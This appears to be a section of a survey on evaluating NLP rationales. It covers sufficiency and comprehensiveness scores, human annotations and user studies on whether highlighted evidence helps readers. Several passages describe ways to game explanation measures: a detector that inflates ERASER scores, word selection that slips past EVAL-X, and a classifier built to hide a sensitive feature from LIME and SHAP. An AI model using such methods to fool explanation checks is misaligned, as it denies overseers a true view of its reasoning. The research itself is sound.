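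The high success rate shows that the choice of words can reverse the prediction, but not that the chosen words were meaningless. Someone who gave a beer a low rating for aroma may still have praised one of its smells, and an attacker could select that praise. Checking this would require reading the attacker's selections. The fall to 50 per cent is also less impressive than it looks, because the predictor was trained against the same attacker.

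Liu and colleagues consider the case of mixed reviews in some detail, since the training might teach the predictor to ignore real praise. Let P1 be the share of positive reviews that contain a certain kind of praise and P2 the share of negative reviews that do. If the generator always selects the praise from positive reviews and the attacker always selects it from negative ones, the predictor's confidence that it indicates a positive review settles at

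1 − P2 / (2(P1 + P2))

With P1 = 0.8 and P2 = 0.2, this is 0.90. If praise is equally common in both, it is 0.75, so the predictor still interprets it correctly. But a full stop is also equally common in both, so by the same formula it would also settle at 0.75. On this analysis, the training makes a code less rewarding than real praise but not worthless.

### Human rationales under the automatic measures

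Agreement scores treat human rationales as the standard for models. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) instead used models to evaluate human rationales, scoring them by sufficiency and comprehensiveness. If people mark the text that models rely on, these scores should be good.

Carton and colleagues used the film reviews, MultiRC, FEVER and e-SNLI from ERASER and added two datasets, WikiAttack and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). WikiAttack contains Wikipedia comments labelled for whether they include a personal attack. Researchers had asked annotators to mark every attack in 1,049 of them. For SST, people had rated the sentiment of every phrase in short excerpts from film reviews, and Carton and colleagues used a program to turn these ratings into rationales. They tested logistic regression, random forests, a recurrent network and RoBERTa,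 a pre-trained language model similar to BERT.

They define sufficiency as one minus the fall in confidence, so higher scores are better, unlike in ERASER. They also count a rise in confidence as no change, which keeps both scores between 0 and 1.

RoBERTa was the most accurate model, but human rationales were less sufficient for it than for logistic regression or random forests on five of the six datasets. For RoBERTa, sufficiency was 0.77 on e-SNLI and 0.85 on MultiRC. Comprehensiveness was between 0.3 and 0.5 for RoBERTa and far lower for the simpler models. Carton and colleagues conclude that human rationales don't necessarily do well on these measures. A model whose selections closely match human rationales may therefore also do badly.

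Their examples show that either the annotator or the measure can be at fault:

| Case | Score | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is that *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The annotator marked the release date but not the album's title in the sentence before | Sufficiency 0.005 | The rationale is incomplete |
| A comment contains two personal attacks, and the annotator marked only one | Comprehensiveness 0.001 | The unmarked attack is enough for the prediction |
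| One sentence has a man who "sits" on a couch, the other a man who is "laying" on it, and the annotator marked these two words | Sufficiency 0.002 | The words are enough for a person, but the model hasn't learned that they conflict |
| A friendly comment contains no attack, so the annotator marked nothing | Sufficiency 0.971 | The model predicts "no attack" even for an empty text |

The last case led Carton and colleagues to correct the scores for what a model does with no text at all. If S0 is the sufficiency of an empty rationale, then

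corrected sufficiency = (sufficiency − S0) / (1 − S0)

corrected comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness / (1 − S0)

Suppose a model is 98 per cent confident that a comment contains no attack. Its confidence is 92 per cent with only the rationale as input and 90 per cent with no input. Sufficiency is 1 − 0.06 = 0.94, which looks high, but an empty rationale would score 1 − 0.08 = 0.92. The corrected score is (0.94 − 0.92)/0.08 = 0.25.

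With this correction, rationales for comments without an attack were barely more informative than an empty text. The correction also removed a difference on FEVER, where comprehensiveness had been higher for refuted claims than for supported ones, but on film reviews and MultiRC it was still higher for the negative class. RoBERTa's accuracy settled after one pass through the training data, but both scores kept fluctuating in later passes even with the correction, so two equally accurate versions of a model can give different results for the same rationales.

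### Accuracy on rationales alone

A fall in confidence doesn't always mean more mistakes. When RoBERTa, trained on full texts, received only the human rationales from MultiRC, its accuracy rose although sufficiency was 0.85. On SST, sufficiency was almost the same but accuracy fell.

Carton and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on rationales alone to let it adapt to shortened texts. This gave better results on four of the six datasets than training on full texts and testing on rationales. On four datasets, at least one of these two versions was more accurate than a model trained and tested on full texts. They consider this promising for research that uses rationales to improve models.

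The largest improvement from this training was on e-SNLI, possibly because the number of marked words was a clue to the label. Annotators marked close to 40 per cent of the words when one sentence followed from the other, but only 16 per cent when the pair was neutral. A model trained on the marked words could use this difference much as the predictor in a degenerate model uses the position of a word, except that here the annotators would have created the code.

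A further experiment deletes words from the rationale at random, a few more each time, and tracks both scores. The deleted words go back into the rest of the text. If one of them is enough for the prediction by itself, comprehensiveness falls quickly. Carton and colleagues interpret the four possible patterns as follows:

| Sufficiency falls | Comprehensiveness falls | What this suggests about the rationale |
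|---|---|---|
| quickly | quickly | It is concise |
| slowly | quickly | Several parts give the same evidence |
| slowly | slowly | It contains irrelevant words |
| quickly | slowly | Its parts are informative only together |

Film reviews, WikiAttack and SST mostly showed the pattern expected when evidence is repeated, while MultiRC and e-SNLI showed the pattern expected when parts of the evidence depend on each other. With a recall of 50% of the marked text, a model may therefore have all the evidence it needs for a film review but too little to answer a MultiRC question.

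### What deletion does to a text

A bad score can also be a side effect of the deletion. A classifier trained on complete sentences may react unpredictably to "sits laying", so its confidence could fall because the text is strange rather than because evidence is missing. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) addresses this problem. "Out of distribution" means unlike the data a model learned from.

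*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to make incomplete texts familiar to the model by adding copies of the training texts with random words hidden. It also describes an earlier approach by Sara Hooker and others, who removed the features with the highest importance scores from the whole dataset and trained a new model on what was left. Hsia and colleagues object that this new model is not the one that needed explaining. The same objection applies to the version of RoBERTa that Carton and colleagues trained on rationales. Training with hidden words avoids this objection only if people go on to use the resulting model.

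The way the words are removed seems to matter less. Kamp and colleagues compared deleting the unmarked words with replacing them by a neutral placeholder and got similar scores. But both methods leave the model with a fragment, so the similar scores don't show that either is harmless.

*Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* uses the two measures as the target of its explanation method. The method gives each word a weight between 0 and 1, which determines how much the word's representation is mixed with that of a meaningless filler. It then adjusts the weights until the model is confident when it receives the highlighted words and not when it receives the rest. The paper acknowledges that such searches easily arrive at bizarre inputs, as when image classifiers made very confident predictions for pictures that resembled random noise. It adds noise during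 the search and encourages neighbouring words to have similar weights, which should help. Still, a high comprehensiveness score is weaker evidence for a method that searches for high scores than for one that does not.

*Breaking Free from MMI* selects words without using the model's predictions. A trained network tends to produce large values for the kinds of input it has learned from and values near zero for unfamiliar input, so the method selects the words that produce the largest values. It aims to find the parts of the text that the network can use, but the paper evaluates the results by agreement with human rationales, which can't confirm that the selected words are the ones the network used.

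### Raising the scores without changing the explanation

Hsia and colleagues tested how far one can raise ERASER's scores without improving the classifier or its rationales. Their method relies on texts with missing words being easy to recognise. They train a BERT model, the case detector, to tell whether an input is an original text, a rationale on its own or a text with its rationale removed. In the last two cases, it also identifies the label that the classifier had predicted for the original.

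They place this detector in front of an ordinary classifier. Original texts still go to the classifier, so their predictions and explanations stay the same. If the detector recognises an isolated rationale, the system reports 100 per cent confidence in the predicted label, and if it recognises a text without its rationale, it reports 0 per cent. Suppose the classifier is 70 per cent confident that a film review is positive and 40 per cent confident once the rationale is removed. Comprehensiveness, the difference between the two, is 0.30. With the detector, the second figure becomes 0 and comprehensiveness rises to 0.70.

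The table shows comprehensiveness when the rationale was the 10 per cent of words with the highest scores:

| Method | Film reviews | Film reviews, with detector | BoolQ | BoolQ, with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The classifier's F1 was the same with and without the detector, at 92.4 on film reviews and 58.4 on BoolQ. Yet random words with the detector scored far higher than LIME without it. Sufficiency improved by only 0.05 on film reviews, because the classifier was already 85.8 per cent confident on average when given only the rationale.

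Removing the rationale does change this system's output, so the scores are accurate in that sense. But they measure how the system treats damaged texts, which people never ask it to classify, not how it classifies complete ones. An honest researcher might never build such a system, but Hsia and colleagues argue that a benchmark exists to encourage people to raise its scores, so a higher score should require real progress.

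Ordinary classifiers may differ in how they treat fragments even though nobody designed them to, which is the more worrying possibility for everyday use. Carton and colleagues found large differences between models, which is consistent with this. Comparing several explanation methods on one classifier is therefore safer than comparing scores from different classifiers, though a method can still do well because the fragments it creates happen to confuse the model.

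Hsia and colleagues also examined EVAL-X, a measure intended to detect codes in select-then-predict models. It uses a separate evaluator, trained to predict the correct labels of texts with random words hidden. If a model selects a full stop to signal a label, the evaluator cannot recover the label from it because it was not trained with that model. Under EVAL-X, rationales count as a code if the evaluator predicts much less accurately from them than the original system does.

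To get around this, Hsia and colleagues first had a classifier predict the label of a film review, then selected the words in the review most typical of that label in the training data, regardless of what the classifier had relied on. With one word per review, the evaluator was right only 61.5 per cent of the time, compared with 92.5 per cent for the classifier, so EVAL-X detected the code. With ten words it was right 83.7 per cent of the time, within the ten-point gap from the classifier that Hsia and colleagues allow, and with 100 words 92.4 per cent. The method is close to the system that Zheng and colleagues imagined, which decides first and then displays suitable sentiment words. Such words may be good evidence for the label, and they might also agree well with human annotations, but neither the EVAL-X score nor the agreement score would show how the classifier made its decision.

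### Planting a shortcut

In all these tests, researchers have to infer what the model relied on. They can avoid this by training a model to rely on a feature they chose. Suppose they add the word "teapot" to many positive film reviews in a training set and to none of the negative ones. If the trained model then classifies negative reviews as positive whenever they contain "teapot", it relies on that word, and a good explanation method should rank the word at or near the top.

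A human annotator would never mark the planted word "teapot" as a reason to see a film, so a method that correctly selects it agrees less with human annotations than one that selects "wonderful acting" from the same review. Planting the word lets researchers tell which explanation is right, which they can't do from human annotations. The test also doesn't depend on how the model reacts to deleted text, because it adds a word and leaves the rest of the review intact.

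*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) proposes a protocol for such tests on text classifiers and two measures of how well a method finds the shortcut. It compares many configurations of the four most popular methods for scoring words. Configurations can differ, for example, in how they turn a gradient into a single score for a word. Some configurations that earlier researchers had dismissed found shortcuts better than those they had recommended. The paper argues that finding shortcuts is a strong use for these methods because a developer who sees the shortcut can correct the data or the model.

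A planted shortcut can also expose an explanation method that fails when a model is built to hide what it relies on. Hsia and colleagues describe an experiment by Dylan Slack and others, who built a classifier that relied on a sensitive feature but behaved differently on the altered inputs that LIME and a similar method, SHAP, use to compute their scores. The sensitive feature no longer ranked as the most important. Because the experimenters had built the classifier, they knew the explanation was wrong.

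The main limitation is that planted shortcuts are simpler than most of what models learn. A method that finds one odd word might not find a combination such as "not" and "disappointed", or a hint spread over a whole paragraph. Researchers also need to check that the model uses the planted word, since it might have learned to classify the reviews without it. A good result with one kind of shortcut doesn't guarantee a good result with another, so a test is most informative when the planted shortcut resembles the ones a developer is worried about, which for a medical classifier might be the name of a hospital.

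### Rationales from language models

A language model can write its own rationale if a user asks which words in a text support its answer, but this doesn't ensure that the model relied on those words. It may have learned from its training data which words people usually give as reasons, and it may have seen the annotations for older datasets such as e-SNLI, which have been public for years. High agreement with human annotations is therefore especially weak evidence that these rationales are faithful.

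*Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (2024) compares these prompted rationales with words chosen by attribution methods, which compute importance scores from the model's internals, such as its gradients. It uses e-SNLI, FEVER and Medical-Bios, and tests faithfulness by checking whether the prediction changes when the input does. The attribution methods were more faithful than prompting. The paper also reports that low accuracy and "collapsing predictions" limit this kind of test. If a model gives nearly every text the same label, removing words will rarely change its answer, so even an accurate rationale will look unfaithful.

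*A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* includes human rationales in the same test. For Mistral and Llama 3, it hides the words that people marked, the words that the model named or the words with the highest attribution scores. It then measures how this changes the gap between the probabilities of the correct answer and the alternative. On RaFoLa, a dataset of news articles about forced labour, hiding the words in the models' own rationales had a different effect from hiding those chosen by an attribution method, so a model's explanation of its answer is not interchangeable with a measurement of which words affected it.

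The comparison favors the human and prompted rationales because of the order in which their words are hidden. Attribution methods rank the words, but people and prompted models pick out words without ranking them, so the paper has to choose an order. It first hides the words that have the greatest effect on the probabilities. This means the outcome of the test determines the order for the human and prompted rationales, while the attribution methods have to rely on their own rankings.

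Liu and colleagues' comparison of Llama with specialised models illustrates how far agreement can be from reliance. The fine-tuned Llama model often gave a rationale without stating whether the review was positive or negative, including in 53.0 per cent of its responses on hotel cleanliness. Its rationales still received an F1 score, although those responses contained no stated prediction for them to explain. When the prompted version answered in the wrong format, Liu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to extract the quoted words, so a second model partly determined the final selection.

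Kalyvas and colleagues found that when language models are asked to edit a text to change their own prediction, larger models more often edit words inside the human rationale. Larger models may rely more on the evidence people use, or they may have a better idea of which words people consider important. Distinguishing these explanations would require checking whether the edits change the prediction, and whether equally small edits elsewhere would change it too.

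### Whether sufficient rationales help a model learn

Kamp and colleagues asked whether human rationales that score well on sufficiency are also useful for training. They fine-tuned four language models, very small by today's standards at 110 to 160 million parameters, on six datasets with three random seeds each. In two of the datasets, the rationale is correct by definition. For example, if the task is to tell whether a sentence mentions a person, the rationale is the person's name.

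Kamp and colleagues use ERASER's formula for sufficiency, so a positive value means that the unmarked context raises the model's confidence, and a negative value means that it lowers it. The average was positive across the tasks for BERT but negative overall for ModernBERT, a newer model of the same type, so the same human rationales can look insufficient for one model and more than sufficient for another. They suggest that the two models may react differently to missing context, such as the words that connect one phrase to the next.

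They compared these values with two measures of learning. The first is how well a model can learn to identify the rationale words, relative to a baseline that gives every word the more common label. The second is the model's F1 after training that steers its attention towards the rationale, divided by its F1 after ordinary training. If F1 rises from 0.80 to 0.84, the ratio is 1.05.

Sufficiency was unrelated to how easily models learned to identify the rationale words, and neither predicted whether a rationale would improve classification. Guiding attention helped BERT when the test texts came from a different domain than the training texts, such as arguments about a new topic, but the results varied with the task and the model. Finding out whether a set of human rationales will improve a classifier therefore requires training the classifier with them and testing it.

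## Studies with users: whether marked evidence helps people

To find out whether rationales help people, researchers have to test them on readers. A reader might find one rationale more convincing than another, make more correct decisions with it, or notice more often that the model is wrong. A rationale that improves one of these outcomes doesn't always improve the others. For example, if a model calls a negative beer review positive and highlights its only sentence of praise, a more convincing highlight makes the reader less likely to notice the mistake.

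### Which rationales people prefer

Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, compared two film-review classifiers that give each sentence a weight. One learned its weights from human rationales and the other from the labels alone. Mechanical Turk workers saw a review's correct label and two copies of the review, each with a different model's three highest-weighted sentences highlighted. They chose the copy whose highlights better supported the label. A result counted only if at least two workers who had passed a test question agreed.

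Workers preferred the model trained on human rationales for 43 per cent of the 166 reviews and the other model for 20 per cent, and judged the two equal for the rest. That is about 72 reviews against 34, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. In one positive review, the first model's top sentence called the performances "absolutely breathtaking", while the other model's top sentence was about the film's plot.

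Strout and colleagues don't report agreement scores, but the model trained on human rationales would very probably score higher. Their study is therefore decent evidence that agreement with human annotations predicts which rationales people prefer. It doesn't show whether rationales help people make decisions, because the workers already knew the label and both models had classified all 166 reviews correctly.

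Strout and colleagues also looked at reviews that both models got wrong. The model trained on human rationales tended to highlight sentences that supported the wrong label, while the other model highlighted more sentences that supported the right one. The published accuracies imply there were only nine such reviews, so the difference may be due to chance. If it isn't, the rationales that people prefer could make a model's mistakes harder to notice.

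### Checking answers on HotpotQA

One HotpotQA question asks for the area of the desert surrounding the town of Ghanzi. The two marked sentences place Ghanzi in the Kalahari Desert and give the desert's area as 900,000 km². Suppose a model answers correctly but shows an irrelevant sentence about the size of Ghanzi in place of the second marked sentence. Its supporting-fact F1 is 0.5, yet a reader can't check the answer because the sentence that contains it is missing.

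In *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering*, Hendrik Schuff, Heike Adel and Ngoc Thang Vu tested how such scores relate to what readers can do. Their 40 participants each saw 25 questions with an answer and its supporting sentences, and judged whether the answer was correct. Each participant saw either the human annotations or the output of one of three models. One was an ordinary HotpotQA model, one selected sentences and discarded its representations of the others before answering, and one was trained with an extra penalty meant to tie the answer to the evidence.

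The researchers also proposed two scores that need no human annotations. LocA measures how often the answer lies inside the displayed sentences:

LocA = I / (A + O)

where A is the number of answers, I is the number inside the displayed sentences and O is the number outside them. If 70 of 100 answers are inside, 10 are outside and 20 come from article titles, which don't count as sentences, LocA is 70/110 = 0.64.

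FARM measures how often the answer changes when up to k sentences are removed:

FARM(k) = c_rel / (1 + c_irr)

Here c_rel is the share of answers that change after removing sentences the model displayed, and c_irr is the share that change after removing sentences it didn't display. For the ordinary model, removing up to four sentences gives 0.771/1.164 = 0.66.

The last column shows the change in the share of answers that participants judged correctly, relative to the ordinary model. All figures are percentages.

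| Model | Supporting-fact F1 | Supporting-fact recall | LocA | FARM(4) | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.3 | 85.3 | 60.5 | 66.2 | – |
| Selects before answering | 80.1 | 85.5 | 70.6 | 75.5 | +9.2 |
| Extra training penalty | 75.6 | 93.3 | 67.9 | 73.3 | +10.8 |

Participants were best at judging answers with the model that had the lowest supporting-fact F1. That model displayed more of the marked sentences, but also more irrelevant ones. The extra evidence may have helped participants more than the irrelevant sentences distracted them.

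Supporting-fact F1 had a correlation of −0.49 with correct judgements, while the new scores, LocA and FARM, had correlations of 0.92 and 0.93. But each correlation is based on only three models, and with three points even 0.99 isn't statistically significant at the usual level. The experiment shows that a model with a lower F1 can serve readers better. It doesn't show that a lower F1 is generally better or that the new scores are reliable.

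Participants also accepted fewer wrong answers with the two new models. The reduction was 9.3 per cent for the model that selects before answering and 6.4 per cent for the one with the penalty. However, participants underestimated the accuracy of the model that selects first by 6.4 per cent on average, so part of its advantage may come from their being more suspicious of all its answers. Participants who saw the human annotations did best, but every answer in that condition was correct, so they could have got a perfect score by accepting everything.

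### Ratings of leaderboard systems

In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) collected ratings for ten systems from the HotpotQA leaderboard and five artificial ones built from the annotations. They recruited 75 Mechanical Turk workers, five for each system, who each rated 25 answers. Workers rated from 1 to 7 how much the evidence helped them decide whether the answer was correct, and how much it helped them understand how the model had reached it. At the end, they completed a usability questionnaire scored out of 100. The table shows the artificial systems and three of the real ones.

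| System | Supporting-fact F1 | Helps to judge the answer | Helps to understand the model | Usability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, marked sentences | 1.00 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 83.3 |
| Correct answers, all sentences | 0.12 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 85.8 |
| Correct answers, random sentences | 0.00 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 15.8 |
| Random answers, marked sentences | 1.00 | 5.4 | 2.1 | 20.8 |
| Random answers, random sentences | 0.00 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 23.3 |
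| FE2H on ALBERT | 0.89 | 6.2 | 6.3 | 97.5 |
| AMGN | 0.88 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 86.7 |
| IRC | 0.79 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 83.3 |

Marked sentences are clearly more helpful than random ones. Workers found them fairly helpful even for judging random answers (5.4), presumably because the sentences showed that the answer was wrong. This is the best sign in these studies that evidence with high agreement can expose an error. However, a random answer is easier to reject than a plausible mistake, and the ratings don't measure how many errors people caught.

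Agreement is much less informative about the real systems. Nine of the ten have a supporting-fact F1 between 0.79 and 0.89, and within this range the ratings don't rise with F1. IRC has the lowest F1 of the nine but one of the highest ratings for helping workers judge the answer, while AMGN has the third-highest F1 and the lowest such rating. Seven of the real systems also had higher usability than the human annotations, as did the system that displayed all ten paragraphs. Schuff and colleagues conclude that users' needs differ from those HotpotQA assumes. That may be true, but with five raters per system, the difference between 85.8 and 83.3 is no evidence for it.

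Most correlations between the automatic scores and the ratings were below 0.5. The correlation with joint F1, which is used to rank systems on the leaderboard, fell from moderately positive among early systems to negative for some ratings among later ones. Schuff and colleagues attribute this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less useful once people try to maximise it. Another possible explanation is that the later systems had similar scores, so noise in the ratings affected their order more.

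LocA didn't do consistently well either. The system S2G-large ranked last among the real systems on LocA but third on usability. LocA is also easy to inflate, since the artificial system that displays every sentence scores 0.998.

Schuff and colleagues recommend reporting several scores and sorting systems into tiers. A system belongs in the top tier if no other system beats it on one score while at least matching it on the rest. This avoids having to weight the scores, but it can rank poor systems too highly. When they applied it to the human ratings, the system that gave random answers with marked sentences reached the top tier.

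### Highlights on beer reviews

People can make better decisions with a model's help simply by accepting its answers, if the model is more accurate than they are. In one earlier experiment on fake hotel reviews, people were 51.1 per cent accurate alone and 74.6 per cent accurate with a model's help, but the model alone was 87.0 per cent accurate. Highlights that only increased people's trust in the model would look useful in such a test.

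Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, therefore chose texts on which people and the model were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 Mechanical Turk workers for three tasks, one of which was to decide whether each of 50 beer reviews was positive or negative. The model was right on 42 of them. About 100 workers in each condition completed this task. Workers earned a bonus if their accuracy was above 90 per cent, which they couldn't reach by always accepting the model's answer.

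Unaided workers were 82 per cent accurate. Workers who saw the model's answer and its confidence were 89 per cent accurate, better than either people or the model alone. Those who also saw the words that LIME highlighted as support for the answer were 88 per cent accurate. The difference between the last two groups wasn't significant (p = 0.24).

Workers with highlights did better when the model was right and worse when it was wrong, and these effects can cancel out in overall accuracy. If highlights raised accuracy by 1 point on the 42 reviews that the model got right and lowered it by 5 points on the other 8, overall accuracy would rise by only 0.04 points. Bansal and colleagues found the same pattern with written explanations for law school admission questions. On book reviews, however, highlights improved accuracy by 5 per cent when the model was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes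 unaided, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing obvious errors taught workers to rely on the model less.

They also tried highlighting evidence for both labels when the model's confidence was below a threshold. This made workers less likely to accept the model's answers in these cases, but it didn't significantly improve their accuracy.

In the comparison most relevant to agreement, one of the researchers picked phrases by hand as convincing evidence for each label. These should resemble human rationales more closely than LIME's words do. On beer reviews, 53 per cent of workers found the explanations with hand-picked phrases useful, compared with 38 per cent for the same kind of explanation with automatic highlights, but the two groups' accuracy didn't differ significantly (p = 0.19). Bansal and colleagues note that this fits an earlier experiment by Buçinca and others, in which people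 preferred one explanation but made better decisions with another.

Workers took only about 17 seconds per review, so they could easily read the whole text. A reader who sees only the rationale depends on it far more. According to *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (2022), rationales that are too short help people no more than a text with random words hidden. Many models in the beer experiments select only 10 per cent of the text. Such a selection could have perfect precision and still be too short to help a reader.

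### Evidence for language-model answers

People who use language models often have to check an answer against a long source, and highlights can save them a good deal of searching. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) notes that search engines built on these models commonly link to the full document, while Elicit, a research tool, presents extracted passages.

*PageGuide* (2026) describes a browser extension that shows users the evidence for an answer on the web page itself. With this evidence, participants correctly judged 86 per cent of correct answers, up from 71 per cent without it, and 70 per cent of incorrect answers, up from 60 per cent. If participants could only accept or reject each answer, they accepted 30 per cent of the incorrect ones instead of 40. Evidence that only made people more trusting would have led them to accept more incorrect answers, not fewer. Participants also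 checked correct answers faster, in 71 seconds instead of 82, but took about as long to check incorrect ones with the evidence as without it.

This result is better than the one on beer reviews, probably for two reasons. Finding the relevant passage on a long page is hard, so people benefit more from help with it. The passage may also contradict the answer, whereas LIME's highlights showed the words that supported the model's label. Even with the evidence marked, participants using PageGuide misjudged 30 per cent of the wrong answers.

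Readers seem to want the evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes a fact-checking experiment in which participants saw a claim, a model's verdict and its certainty, and could click to reveal two passages of evidence. Some also saw a written explanation. Sixty-four per cent of participants opened both passages for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Participants found the written explanations especially useful when the model was correct or very certain, although readers need a warning least in those cases.

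These experiments don't relate the benefit to agreement with human annotations. *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?* (Joshi, Liu and colleagues, 2023) examined this for written explanations and found that similarity to a reference explanation is a poor indicator of whether an explanation helps people answer a question. A better indicator was whether it helps with similar questions that the reader hasn't seen. The finding may only partly apply to extractive rationales, because two written explanations can make the same point in different words, which is less of a problem when both consist of sentences from the same text.

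### Which outcomes agreement predicts

Of the three outcomes, preference has the clearest link to agreement with human annotations. For correct decisions, agreement seems to distinguish relevant from irrelevant text, but there is no good evidence that higher agreement helps people decide correctly once a system already selects mostly relevant text.

Whether agreement with annotators predicts that people will notice errors probably depends on which predictions researchers score. When the model is wrong, a rationale that matches the annotators' contradicts its answer and may alert the reader, while a convincing rationale for the wrong label has the opposite effect. An average F1 hides this difference because most predictions are usually correct. At the beer experiment's 84 per cent accuracy, wrong predictions would make up only 16 per cent of the average. Scoring the wrong predictions separately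 would be more informative, though none of these studies tested whether that score predicts how many errors readers catch.

Sample size limits some of these findings much more than others. With about 100 workers per condition, the beer result makes a gain of more than about one percentage point from LIME's highlights unlikely. The HotpotQA ratings of how well the evidence helped workers judge an answer are far less precise. Their standard deviation was 1.88, and if most of that variation was between people, the average of five raters would have a standard error of about 0.8, which is larger than the gap between AMGN and IRC. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) describes a potentially useful test, in which people read ranked evidence until they feel they have enough, but only five people took part, all with a background in computer science.

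Paid crowd workers are reasonable stand-ins for ordinary readers of beer reviews, and the accuracy bonuses gave them a reason to be careful. Their behaviour is much less useful for predicting how a doctor would use highlights in a medical report. A doctor may recognise bad evidence that a crowd worker would accept, but may also have less time to check it, and accepting a wrong answer has far more serious consequences than losing a small bonus.
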